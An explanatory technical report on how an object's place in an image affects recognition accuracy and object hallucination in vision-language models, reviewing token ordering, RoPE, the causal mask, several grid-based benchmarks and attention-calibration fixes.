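# How an object's position in an image affects the accuracy and hallucinations of multimodal models

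## How does an image become a sequence of tokens, and why might place matter?

Multimodal models are AI systems that accept more than one kind of input. This report covers vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. Such a model can correctly report a dog in one part of a picture and miss the same dog in another. The location gap is the difference in a model's performance between places in the image when the object and the question stay the same. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) moved one picture around a three-by-three grid of pictures and found that accuracy changed with its position in every model they tested. The cause is less settled, and understanding the candidate explanations requires knowing how a model turns an uploaded image into an answer.

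### From pixels to image tokens

Most current models have three parts. A vision encoder turns pixels into vectors, a projector converts those vectors into the format of a language model's word vectors, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026) describes the field as having converged on this design. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the open model LLaVA-1.5. It is old by now, but it is simple, and much of the work on location uses it or a close relative.

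Before any neural network runs, LLaVA-1.5 pads the image to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). A photograph of 1,344 × 756 pixels therefore shrinks by a factor of four, to 336 × 189, and padding fills the other 44 per cent of the square. A road sign 56 pixels wide shrinks to 14 pixels.

The vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP, a model that its developers trained to match images with captions. It is a vision transformer, the type of network that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch much as a language model treats a word. An image of H × W pixels with patches of P × P pixels gives

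$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. With 336-pixel images and 14-pixel patches, N is 576, or 24 rows of 24. The encoder flattens each patch into a list of 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), maps the list to a vector, and adds a position embedding, a learned vector that belongs to one place in the grid.

Without the position embedding, the encoder would have no record of where a patch came from. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured its effect on image classification. Accuracy was 61.4 per cent with no position embeddings, 64.2 per cent when they numbered the patches in raster order (left to right, top row to bottom row), and 64.0 per cent when they gave each patch separate codes for its row and column. In the encoder, raster order only numbers the patches. Every patch exchanges information with every other patch, so by the last layer the vector for the top-left corner can carry information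 from the bottom-right.

The projector in the first LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, is a single learned matrix W that turns the encoder's features Z into the language model's inputs H:

$$H = W \cdot Z$$

LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead. The network takes in 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers and outputs 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). These output vectors are the image tokens. Each represents one patch or, in other models, a few merged patches. Because this kind of projector processes every patch vector separately with the same weights, it cannot favour one position over another unless the encoder's vectors already differ by position.

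Newer models mostly keep the same scheme but change the number of patches and tokens. InternVL3.5-14B divides one 448-pixel view into 32 × 32 patches and merges each 2 × 2 block into one token, so the language model receives 256 image tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 starts with 896 pixels and 4,096 patches, which it averages down to the same 256 tokens. Models with a resampler depart further from the scheme. This module compresses the patch features into a fixed set of learned query tokens. BLIP-2's resampler has 32 query tokens, which need not correspond to places in the image or follow raster order.

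### The causal mask

The language model receives one long sequence. In the usual LLaVA layout a fixed system message stands first, then the image tokens in raster order, then the question, and the model appends its answer at the end. (In training the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues chose at random whether the first question stood before or after the image.)

At each layer of the network every token gathers information from other tokens, an operation called attention. Token i has a query vector q, each token j has a key vector k and a value vector v, and the weight that token i gives to token j is

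$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

where d is the length of the vectors and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Token i then takes in the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The remaining term, M, is the mask. In the vision encoder it is zero everywhere. In the language model it is

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

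The causal mask sets the attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Text models need this mask because they learn by predicting the next token, which would otherwise be visible to them. Image patches don't need it, since the model receives them all at once, but the standard design applies it to them too.

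LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens form a grid of 24 rows and 24 columns. With rows and columns numbered from 1, the token at row r and column c is number p = 24(r − 1) + c in the sequence of image tokens. It can attend to p image tokens, including itself, and is 577 − p places before the first token of the question.

| Position in the image | Place p | Image tokens it can attend to | Distance to first question token |
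|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1 | 576 |
| Top right | 24 | 24 | 553 |
| Row 12, column 12 | 276 | 276 | 301 |
| Bottom left | 553 | 553 | 24 |
| Bottom right | 576 | 576 | 1 |

The top-left token cannot receive information from later image tokens, however many layers the language model has. This disadvantage is smaller than one would expect from the figures 1 and 576, because the encoder has already mixed information across the whole image, and the question tokens, which come after the image, can attend to all 576 image tokens.

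Raster order also distorts the distances between patches. Two patches side by side are one place apart in the sequence, while two patches one above the other are 24 places apart. The last patch of one row and the first patch of the next are adjacent in the sequence, although they are on opposite edges of the picture.

The last two columns of the table always add up to 577, so a token with little earlier context is also far from the question. An experiment that only moves an object around the picture therefore cannot separate these two effects, but it can still provide evidence about token order in general. Moving an object from the left edge to the right shifts its tokens by at most 23 places, while moving it from top to bottom shifts them by as many as 552. If token order is the cause, performance should differ mainly between top and bottom, and a large difference between left and right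 would suggest another cause.

### RoPE and long-term decay

Distance in the sequence matters because of the position code. Each token has a position id, the number (in some models a tuple of numbers) that tells the language model where the token stands. Most of the models at issue use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed. RoPE splits each query and key into d/2 pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the position id. For position id m, the i-th pair undergoes the rotation

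$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta_i & -\sin m\theta_i \\ \sin m\theta_i & \cos m\theta_i \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_i = 10000^{-2(i-1)/d}$$

The first pair turns by a full radian per place and the last by about a ten-thousandth of that. Write R with subscript m for all these rotations together. A query at position m and a key at position n then give the score

$$(R_m q)^{\top}(R_n k) = q^{\top} R_{n-m}\, k$$

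so the absolute positions drop out and only the relative distance n − m remains. A longer system message ahead of the image changes nothing between the image and the question.

Long-term decay is the tendency of RoPE attention to weaken as the distance between two tokens grows. The pairs of nearby tokens still roughly line up, so their contributions to the score add, but over longer distances the pairs turn by very different amounts and partly cancel. If a query and key had 64 pairs that matched exactly and contributed equally, their score would be 97 per cent of its maximum at one place apart and about 23 per cent at 576 places apart. Real queries and keys don't match this neatly, and a trained model can rely on the slowly turning pairs, which hardly change over 576 places. Su and colleagues derived only an upper bound on the score that broadly falls with distance, so the score itself need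 not fall. They considered the decay an advantage because distant words in a text tend to have less to do with each other.

Decay with distance seems less desirable in images than in text. Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, argue that the top of a picture should not have less influence just because its tokens are far from the question. Researchers disagree about whether decay works this way in trained models. *HoPE* (2024) argues that it does not describe language models, and Zhu and colleagues argue that it does not cause the gaps in performance between image locations.

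Some new models still use one-dimensional position ids for image tokens. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) keeps them in its language model on the grounds that the encoder already records the spatial layout and that the developers can reuse a text model unchanged. It also raises the constant from 10,000 to 1.6 million, which slows most of the rotations.

### Object hallucination and the POPE test

Much of the interest in location grew out of work on object hallucination, in which a model misstates which objects are in an image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found the problem to be severe in the models of that year. They first used an older measure, CHAIR, which is the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the image, but it proved unstable. For the first LLaVA, the share rose from 10.5 to 18.8 per cent when the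 request changed from a short caption to a brief description.

Their replacement, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE), consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", half about present objects and half about absent ones. The absent objects come from three kinds of sampling. Random sampling picks any absent object, popular sampling picks the absent objects most frequent in the whole dataset, and adversarial sampling picks those that most often accompany the objects in the picture, such as a keyboard when the picture shows a laptop. The version in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses 500 images from each of three datasets, with six questions per image for each kind of sampling, or 27,000 questions in all. The test is still in use, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models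 via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

POPE's accuracy score combines two errors, reporting a dog that isn't in the image and missing one that is. Only a dog that is in the image has a location, so when researchers sort POPE-style answers by the object's position, they usually measure how often the model misses an object, even if they report the result as hallucination.

### Where a location gap could come from

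Preprocessing could damage an object before the encoder receives it. Shrinking an image removes detail from small objects anywhere in it, but cropping removes only what is near the edge, and tiling splits objects that cross a border between tiles. A high-resolution variant of LLaVA-1.5 divides the image into tiles, encodes each one separately, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image to supply the context that the tiles lack.

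The vision encoder could represent some parts of an image better than others. It learns a separate position embedding for each patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that these embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the encoder has to learn all spatial relations from the training images. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen while they trained LLaVA, so any unevenness in its features would have passed to the projector and the language model.

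The training data could also be lopsided. Framing bias refers to regularities in where photographers put objects and in what captions mention. LLaVA learned first from image–caption pairs, then from dialogues that GPT-4 wrote from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. If no caption mentions a dog in the corner of an image, a model can learn little about the dog in the caption stage.

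Token order could matter because the causal mask leaves the top rows with less context, or because the position code puts them further from the question. Zhu and colleagues favour the first explanation, and Xing and colleagues favour the second. As the table shows, raster order makes the two effects vary together, so separating them requires changing the model.

The test itself could also create or hide a gap in accuracy between locations. An object pasted onto a strange background may be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to its position. A model's tendency to answer yes can hide a gap. In Li and colleagues' random-sampling test, the first LLaVA answered yes to 95 per cent of all questions and to 99.8 per cent of those about objects that were present, which left almost no room for accuracy to vary with location.

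Average scores can be just as uninformative about the effect of location. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled LLaVA-1.5's image tokens before the language model received them, and the POPE score fell only from 87.3 to 87.1. This is a reason not to assume that token order matters much for yes/no questions about objects. It doesn't rule out differences in accuracy between locations, because shuffling scatters each object's tokens over the whole sequence, which could even out those differences without changing the average.

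## In which parts of an image are models more and less accurate?

Controlled tests have found that most of the models tested are more accurate in some parts of an image than in others, but the weak areas vary by model. Some models do worse at the top of the image, others at the bottom, on the right or in the centre. In the largest test, accuracy in the best and worst areas differed by 1.6 percentage points for one model and 22.4 for another.

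Tests measure these gaps better when they keep the object and the question fixed and change only the object's position. Ordinary photographs are a poor way to measure them because the object that matters is often near the centre, and an object at the edge may also be smaller or partly cut off.

### Two ways of moving an object

*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures of one simple object on a plain background. The 72 objects combined four shapes, six colours and three kinds of surface (matte, glossy or neither). Each object appeared in every cell of a nine-by-nine grid, for 5,832 pictures. Each question asked for the object's shape, colour or sheen and listed the possible answers in shuffled order. The study used four open models from 2024: LLaVA-NeXT, the successor of LLaVA-1.5, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Molmo and Qwen2-VL with 7 billion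 each.

Each cell's accuracy on shape or colour is based on 72 answers, so a single error lowers it by 1.4 percentage points. A sample of this size can show weak regions but is too small to rank neighbouring cells. The pictures are also much simpler than anything a user would upload. Rizzoli and colleagues repeated the test with a giraffe, an elephant and a zebra from real photographs, but three pictures per cell are too few to map accuracy across the image.

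The other large test uses real images. In *From Bias to Balance*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 captioned images from LAION, a large public collection, and placed each in a three-by-three grid with eight random others. They asked models whether any of the nine images matched the caption, and the right answer was always yes. They tested the matching image in all nine cells, which gave 90,000 questions. They revised the paper in February 2026 under the title *Beyond the Vision Encoder*.

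These are the accuracies from the first version, in per cent:

| Place of the matching picture | Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | Gemma3-12B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 68.91 | 75.71 | 83.77 | 81.86 | 82.25 |
| Top centre | 77.62 | 77.75 | 83.05 | 80.00 | 81.82 |
| Top right | 70.89 | 71.67 | 78.11 | 81.67 | 82.58 |
| Middle left | 58.54 | 70.98 | 85.11 | 83.81 | 82.39 |
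| Centre | 69.82 | 65.87 | 84.43 | 81.71 | 81.47 |
| Middle right | 62.52 | 68.35 | 78.98 | 83.58 | 81.66 |
| Bottom left | 55.20 | 65.87 | 84.41 | 84.15 | 82.52 |
| Bottom centre | 63.89 | 72.40 | 82.87 | 82.62 | 81.92 |
| Bottom right | 57.15 | 68.81 | 77.60 | 83.05 | 81.00 |

The original table has two misprints. It gives Gemma3's average as 0.82, whereas the nine cells give 82.04, and it labels the results of the unmodified LLaVA-v1.6 with the name of a modified version. Averaging the cells by row and by column makes the patterns easier to see:

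| Model | Average | Range | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Left column | Centre column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 64.9 | 22.4 | 72.5 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 60.9 | 70.4 | 63.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 70.8 | 11.9 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.0 | 7.5 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.5 | 4.2 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
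| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.0 | 1.6 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 81.7 |

With 10,000 answers per cell, most of these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The exception is the 1.6-point gap that Zhu and colleagues measured for the larger Qwen model. If that model's true accuracy were 82 per cent in every cell and its answers were independent, chance alone would separate the best and worst of the nine cells by about 1.1 points. Chance differences should be somewhat smaller than that because the same images appear in every cell, so the gap may be real, but it is too small to matter for most uses.

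Zhu and colleagues measure the spread by variance, which is 54.90 for Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT and 0.28 for the larger Qwen model. The first version of their paper divides the sum of squared deviations by eight, one less than the number of cells. The revised version calculates variance differently, so its variances aren't comparable with those in the first version, though the ranges are.

### Top and bottom

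In the grid of simple objects, LLaVA-NeXT 13B named 97 per cent of shapes correctly. Its accuracy was 83 per cent in one top corner (12 errors) and 90 per cent in the other (7 errors), but 100 per cent in almost every cell of the lower part. A model with the same accuracy everywhere would make about two errors per cell. The 7B version was also weaker in the top corners and nearly perfect at the bottom. Rizzoli and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to rely on the last image tokens. Because both sizes show it, they suspect that it comes from the data LLaVA's developers used to train the projector.

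Two closely related models showed the opposite pattern in the test with nine pictures. Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT averaged 72.5 per cent in the top row and 58.7 per cent in the bottom row, and LLaVA-v1.6 also did best at the top. LLaVA-v1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT, so all four models belong to one family, but Rizzoli and colleagues used versions built on the language model Vicuna, while Zhu and colleagues used versions built on Mistral and Llama 3.

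The tasks also differ, since the model names a lone star in one and matches a caption to one of nine photographs in the other. Nobody has run both tests on the same LLaVA-NeXT model, so it is unclear whether the language model or the task reverses the pattern. Either way, these models share the standard design, so that design alone doesn't determine at which end of the image they will be less accurate.

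If long-term decay caused the gaps, accuracy should rise in raster order. Across the nine cells, the correlation between accuracy and raster order is −0.71 for Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT and +0.60 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Nine cells are few for a correlation, but the difference in sign supports Zhu and colleagues' view that decay isn't the general explanation. The causal mask also has trouble explaining this difference if one expects it always to make the top row least accurate.

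When Rizzoli and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL for colours, its least accurate cells were also more often in the last row, but most of this apparent weakness could come from the form of its answers. The model was right 99 per cent of the time, which leaves about 60 errors across 81 cells. Roughly 50 of its answers fell outside the list of options or named several options at once, and Rizzoli and colleagues counted those as errors.

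### Left and right

Gemma3 has the clearest gap between left and right. Its accuracy averaged 84.4 per cent in the left column and 78.2 per cent in the right, while its top and bottom rows differed by no more than a tenth of a point. It was less accurate in each of the three right-hand cells than in any of the other six.

Token order probably doesn't explain this, because it should mainly cause differences between the top and bottom of an image. If Gemma 3's 256 image tokens keep the layout of the image, moving a picture from the left column to the right shifts its tokens by only about 11 places in the sequence, while moving it from the top row to the bottom shifts them by about 170.

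Molmo was least accurate on the right too. It named shapes almost perfectly everywhere except in the top right cell, where its accuracy on colour was also lowest. On sheen, it was less accurate across the whole right side, and again least accurate near the top right corner. Rizzoli and colleagues suggest a bias in the model but do not identify its source.

The weakest column varies by model and isn't always the one on the right. Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT did worst in the left column, 9.5 points below the centre column, and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model did slightly worse in the centre column than on either side.

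### Centre and edges

On questions about sheen, LLaVA-NeXT 13B was most accurate near the centre of the image, where it reached 81 per cent, and least accurate towards the corners, where it fell to 45. There were only two possible answers, so 45 per cent is no better than guessing. The pattern was very different for shape, where the same model did as well in the bottom corners as in the middle. The areas where a model is weak can therefore depend on the question.

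The 36-point difference between the best and worst cells overstates the real gap. The model's overall accuracy on sheen was only 64 per cent, and with 72 or fewer answers per cell, chance alone would make the best and worst of 81 cells differ by around 30 points. A real gap is plausible because the more accurate cells are grouped near the centre and the less accurate ones towards the corners. Molmo's accuracy on sheen was also higher near the centre.

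Fan, Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about centres and edges. In *V2R-Bench* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), they tested 21 models on images in which they varied an object's place, size, rotation and background. One task was to name the object and another was to give the direction of an arrow. The conference version, *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), specifies 90 kinds of object and eight directions, so guessing would give 1.1 and 12.5 per cent. For seven open models they compared accuracy in the middle of the image with accuracy in the surrounding area:

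| Model | Objects, middle | Objects, surrounding | Arrows, middle | Arrows, surrounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 17.94 | 19.99 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.83 | 1.89 | 15.33 | 18.02 |
| Vila | 1.87 | 1.93 | 16.85 | 17.83 |
| Ovis | 2.07 | 2.11 | 23.77 | 31.08 |
| InternVL | 2.01 | 2.79 | 21.58 | 30.26 |
| Qwen2-VL | 5.78 | 7.02 | 39.36 | 44.08 |
| LLaMA3.2-11B-V | 3.72 | 6.58 | 27.19 | 35.88 |

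Every model did better away from the middle of the image on both tasks. Fan and colleagues find this surprising because earlier theory suggests that vision networks perceive central regions best.

However, the results for objects are weak evidence. Four of the seven models are barely above guessing, and their gaps are at most 0.06 points. Distinguishing a gap that small from chance would require about 400,000 images in each region, but the whole benchmark has 428,000 images for all its tasks and variations. The results for arrows are better evidence, with gaps of 1.0 to 8.7 points, though the weakest models are close to guessing there too.

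Zhu and colleagues' data from a grid of nine pictures provide an independent check. Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT was 5.5 points more accurate in the centre cell than in the other eight on average, and Gemma3 was 2.7 points more accurate. LLaVA-v1.6 was 5.6 points less accurate in the centre, and the two Qwen models were less accurate there by under a point. So not all models are more accurate at the edges, even among those whose overall accuracy is far above guessing.

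V2R-Bench's own figures also show signs of errors. Its table of overall results lists LLaVA-1.5's accuracy as 5.6 per cent on objects and 39.9 per cent on arrows when their position varies. Both are well above the model's accuracy in the middle of the image and in the surrounding area, although an average over the whole image would have to lie between the accuracies for those two regions. The tables may be based on different images, but V2R-Bench does not explain the difference.

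In the same table, InternVL-Mono and LLaMA3.2-11B-V have identical accuracies in all eight columns, and these duplicates remain in the conference version. For nine of the 21 models, accuracy is higher with rotated images than with moved images by exactly 0.8 points for objects and exactly 2.5 points for arrows. Separate measurements would be unlikely to produce the same differences for so many models. Until someone repeats the tests, the overall table is weak evidence, and the claim about edges needs other support.

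### Why a poor model can look consistent

V2R-Bench also measures how steady a model's performance is. Fan and colleagues define consistency as

$$C = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v}\left(M_v - \bar{M}\right)^2}$$

Mᵥ is the model's score, from 0 to 1, on one variation of the image (such as one place for the object), and M̄ is its mean score over all N variations. The square root is the standard deviation of the scores, so a model with the same score on every variation gets a consistency of 1.

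The trouble is that a model with very low scores has little room to vary. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the mean of the squared scores can't exceed the mean score. It follows that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v}\left(M_v - \bar{M}\right)^2 \le \bar{M}\left(1 - \bar{M}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad C \ge 1 - \sqrt{\bar{M}\left(1 - \bar{M}\right)}$$

A model that is never right has perfect consistency. The lowest possible consistency is 0.86 at a mean accuracy of 2 per cent, and 0.5 at 50 per cent.

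Suppose one model recognises 4 per cent of objects in the left half of an image and none in the right half. Its mean is 2 per cent, its standard deviation is 2 points and its consistency is 0.98. A second model recognises 80 per cent on the left and 60 per cent on the right, and its consistency is 0.90. The formula rates the first model as more consistent even though it recognises nothing in half of the image. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would reverse the order, giving 100 per cent for the first model and 14 per cent for the second.

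The robustness scores that Fan and colleagues publish combine consistency with the similarity of a model's answers to each other, in meaning and in wording, and with ratings from a language model judge. A model that gives the same wrong answer everywhere also scores highly on similarity, so high robustness in this benchmark isn't evidence that a model has no location gap. For objects in different places, the version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Mistral has a robustness of 96.8 with an accuracy of 1.7 per cent, while Molmo has a lower robustness of 91.1 with an accuracy of 26.0 per cent.

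### Saying where an object is

Locating an object, which researchers call grounding, is a different task from recognising it. Rizzoli and colleagues tested a simple form of grounding by asking models which of nine equal sections of the image, named from "top left" to "bottom right", contained the object. The best models, Molmo and Qwen2-VL, were right 62 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

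They report results by section as F1 scores, which combine how often the model finds the objects in a section with how often it is right when it names that section:

| Section | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Molmo | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 61 | 58 | 74 | 70 |
| Top centre | 43 | 44 | 54 | 64 |
| Top right | 56 | 59 | 74 | 75 |
| Centre left | 6 | 7 | 40 | 15 |
| Centre | 30 | 43 | 53 | 66 |
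| Centre right | 4 | 23 | 46 | 19 |
| Bottom left | 45 | 62 | 72 | 70 |
| Bottom centre | 41 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
| Bottom right | 53 | 62 | 76 | 67 |

Unlike the recognition results, these results are similar across models. All four models do worst at the left and right ends of the middle band and do well in the corners. This pattern may be due more to how the models label positions than to how well they see. A model can perceive a star accurately and still draw the line between "top left" and "centre left" in a different place from the researchers. Molmo and Qwen2-VL rarely confused top with bottom or left with right, which suggests that most of their errors were between neighbouring sections.

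People also divide the image differently from the researchers. Rizzoli and colleagues showed the 81 pictures of a yellow star to crowd workers and collected eight answers for each. The workers' answers matched the researchers' sections 73 per cent of the time. They divided the image vertically into three equal bands, but horizontally they used "centre" only for the middle column of cells and called everything else left or right. Some of the models' errors therefore reflect an arbitrary boundary between sections.

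A better test would ask for coordinates or a bounding box and measure the error in pixels at each location. Fan and colleagues asked six models for the coordinates of points, and the models did poorly, but the scores are averages over the whole image. None of the three groups reports pixel errors by location, so it remains unknown whether models place objects more precisely in some parts of an image than in others.

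### Larger, closed and newer models

Larger models may have smaller accuracy gaps between positions, but the evidence is limited. The range fell from 4.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 1.6 in the 32-billion version, while average accuracy dropped half a point. But LLaVA-NeXT 13B was weak in the top corners, like the 7-billion version. Fan and colleagues also report that larger models are steadier, but they base this on the robustness score.

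Location is also only one of several factors that affect accuracy, and often not the largest. When Rizzoli and colleagues halved the width and height of their objects, LLaVA-NeXT 13B lost 4 points on shape, less than it lost in the top corners. But with the animals from photographs, LLaVA-NeXT 7B lost 50 points at the same image size. Fan and colleagues found that LLaVA's accuracy fell steeply as objects shrank to about 1% of the image, and stayed low for smaller objects. If object size varies with location in a test, researchers could easily mistake one effect for the other.

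All the models with published maps have open weights, and the newest of them, Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL, date from 2025. Fan and colleagues included one closed model, GPT-4o, in their overall table. It had the highest accuracy when objects changed place (31.5 per cent on objects and 78.2 per cent on arrows), but they don't break its results down by location. They also show examples in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answer wrongly or deny being able to see the content, but there are too few to establish a difference in accuracy between locations.

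No controlled test of the effect of image location appears to include a closed model or one released in 2026. Closed models would not be hard to test, since both grid designs need only images, questions and the model's answers.

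## Do hallucinations also depend on where an object lies?

Most models miss objects more often in some parts of an image than in others. Standard hallucination scores don't show whether models also invent objects more often in some parts, because the scores average over the whole image. Methods that even out a model's attention across the image improve those averages. But for one model whose published scores allow a check, the gain came from fewer claims that absent objects were present, not from fewer missed objects.

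### Misses and false alarms

Papers on object hallucination often combine misses (denying an object that is there) with false alarms (reporting one that isn't), as POPE's accuracy score does, but only false alarms involve inventing an object. An absent object has no location, so testing whether false alarms depend on location requires placing a lookalike at each position, such as a fox that the model could mistake for a dog.

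Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well an observer can tell two cases apart from how ready the observer is to say yes. The hit rate H is the share of yes answers when the object is present, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of yes answers when it is absent. Sensitivity, written d′, is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where z converts a rate into a point on the standard normal curve: 0 for 50 per cent, 0.84 for 80 per cent and 1.28 for 90 per cent. A d′ of zero means that the observer can't tell the cases apart at all. The formula assumes that the observer's evidence is equally noisy whether or not the object is there, which is a simplification.

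Suppose a model has 90 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms at the top of the image, and 80 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms at the bottom. Its d′ is about 2.12 in both places (1.28 + 0.84 at the top and 0.84 + 1.28 at the bottom). The 10-point gap in hits reflects only a greater tendency to say yes about the top, but someone who saw only the hit rates would conclude that the model detects objects better there.

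Differences of this kind do occur in practice. In POPE, half the questions concern present objects, so anyone can recover both rates from the accuracy A and the F1 score S that papers usually publish:

$$H = \frac{S\,(1-A)}{1-S}, \qquad F = H + 1 - 2A$$

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial questions about images from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, is 79.0 per cent in the revised paper by Zhu, Bai and colleagues and 78.9 per cent in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Attention Calibration* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025). But the F1 scores imply a hit rate of 73 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent in the first paper, and 88 and 31 per cent in the second. Nominally the same model therefore has hit rates nearly 16 points apart but almost the same sensitivity (d′ of about 1.65 and 1.70), perhaps because the two groups worded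 the questions or sampled the answers differently.

### A test in which yes is always right

This matters for the test in which Zhu, Bai and colleagues moved a picture around a three-by-three grid, because the right answer was always yes. The prompt allows only "Yes" or "No", and neither the main text nor the appendices describe any grids without a matching picture. A model that always outputs "Yes" would therefore score 100 per cent in every cell. The accuracies are hit rates, and there are no false-alarm rates to compare them with.

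The gaps between cells are still meaningful. The question doesn't mention a location, so a grid without a match would give a model a single false-alarm rate, F, for the whole grid. A general tendency to say yes raises hits in all nine cells, so it can't by itself make one cell better than another. If F is the same for all cells, subtracting one cell's d′ from another's cancels it out. The difference in d′ between the best and worst cells is then about 0.63 for Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT, 0.28 for Gemma3 and 0.06 for the larger Qwen2.5-VL model.

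A model's readiness to report a match can also vary by position, however. A model might give extra weight to whatever is in the top row. It would then find more of the real matches there, but it would also mistake near matches there for real ones more often. A higher hit rate in the top row therefore doesn't show that the model perceives that row better.

Comparisons of a model before and after a change are even less reliable. When Zhu, Bai and colleagues gave all image tokens the same position id, Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 65 to 96 per cent and barely varied between cells. A model that had started answering yes to nearly every question would produce the same figures.

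Rizzoli and colleagues' grid of simple objects avoids this problem because the model has to choose among shapes, colours or surfaces. It could still favour one option, but it can't score well by agreeing.

Fixing the nine-picture test would require a second set of grids in which a near match replaces the picture that fits the caption, such as a photograph of a fox where the caption describes a dog. Each cell would then have its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. With 1,000 grids of each kind per cell, and rates around 80 and 10 per cent, the standard error of d′ would be about 0.07, which is small enough to detect a gap like Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT's. The near matches would have to be similar enough to cause some false alarms, because z is infinite at rates of 0 and 100 per cent.

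### Attention that favours certain places

Research on hallucination has mostly studied location through attention. Zhu, Tao and colleagues use the term "spatial perception bias" for attention that favours certain image tokens whatever they show. They asked models to describe a plain white image in detail. Although every part of the image looks the same, LLaVA-1.5's attention increased in raster order towards the bottom right, as Xing and colleagues' account of long-term decay predicts. In mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-NeXT, attention peaked elsewhere, with no obvious order.

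This is evidence against applying one fixed reordering of the tokens to every model, and Zhu, Tao and colleagues proposed two ways of correcting the attention itself. Uniform Attention Calibration (UAC) needs no training. It records the attention that each image token j receives on the white image, written ã, and rescales the attention a on every later image:

$$a'_j = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(\tilde a)}{\tilde a_j}\, a_j$$

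If a token received three times the average attention on the white image, UAC divides its attention by three from then on.

Dynamic Attention Calibration (DAC) is a small trained network inside the language model's attention. In LLaVA-1.5, it adjusts the 576 attention scores for the image tokens before the softmax. To make training data, the researchers cut labelled objects out of photographs, resized them to between 1/14 and 1/2 of the image's height and width, and placed them on a white background. They paired each cut-out with one question about the object shown and one about an absent object. The training rewards correct answers and outputs that stay consistent wherever the object is.

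These are their results for LLaVA-1.5. The POPE figures are F1 scores on COCO images, and MME is a wider test of perception, here limited to four parts that concern the existence, number, position and colour of objects:

| Measure | No calibration | With UAC | With DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, random sampling | 89.3 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| POPE, popular sampling | 85.8 | 87.6 | 89.1 |
| POPE, adversarial sampling | 80.8 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
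| Captions with an invented object (%) | 51.3 | 49.0 | 30.8 |
| Invented share of objects mentioned (%) | 16.8 | 14.9 | 12.7 |
| MME | 565.3 | 638.3 | 656.7 |

The two caption measures come from CHAIR. The paper swaps their definitions, so the row labels here follow the usual ones, which fit the values much better. UAC does little to improve captions, which the researchers attribute to its reliance on a single blank image.

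With DAC, the share of captions with an invented object fell by 20 points, or 40 per cent, while the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell by only 24 per cent. Captions that mention fewer objects would produce this pattern, and the CHAIR results don't include a count of the real objects that the captions still mention.

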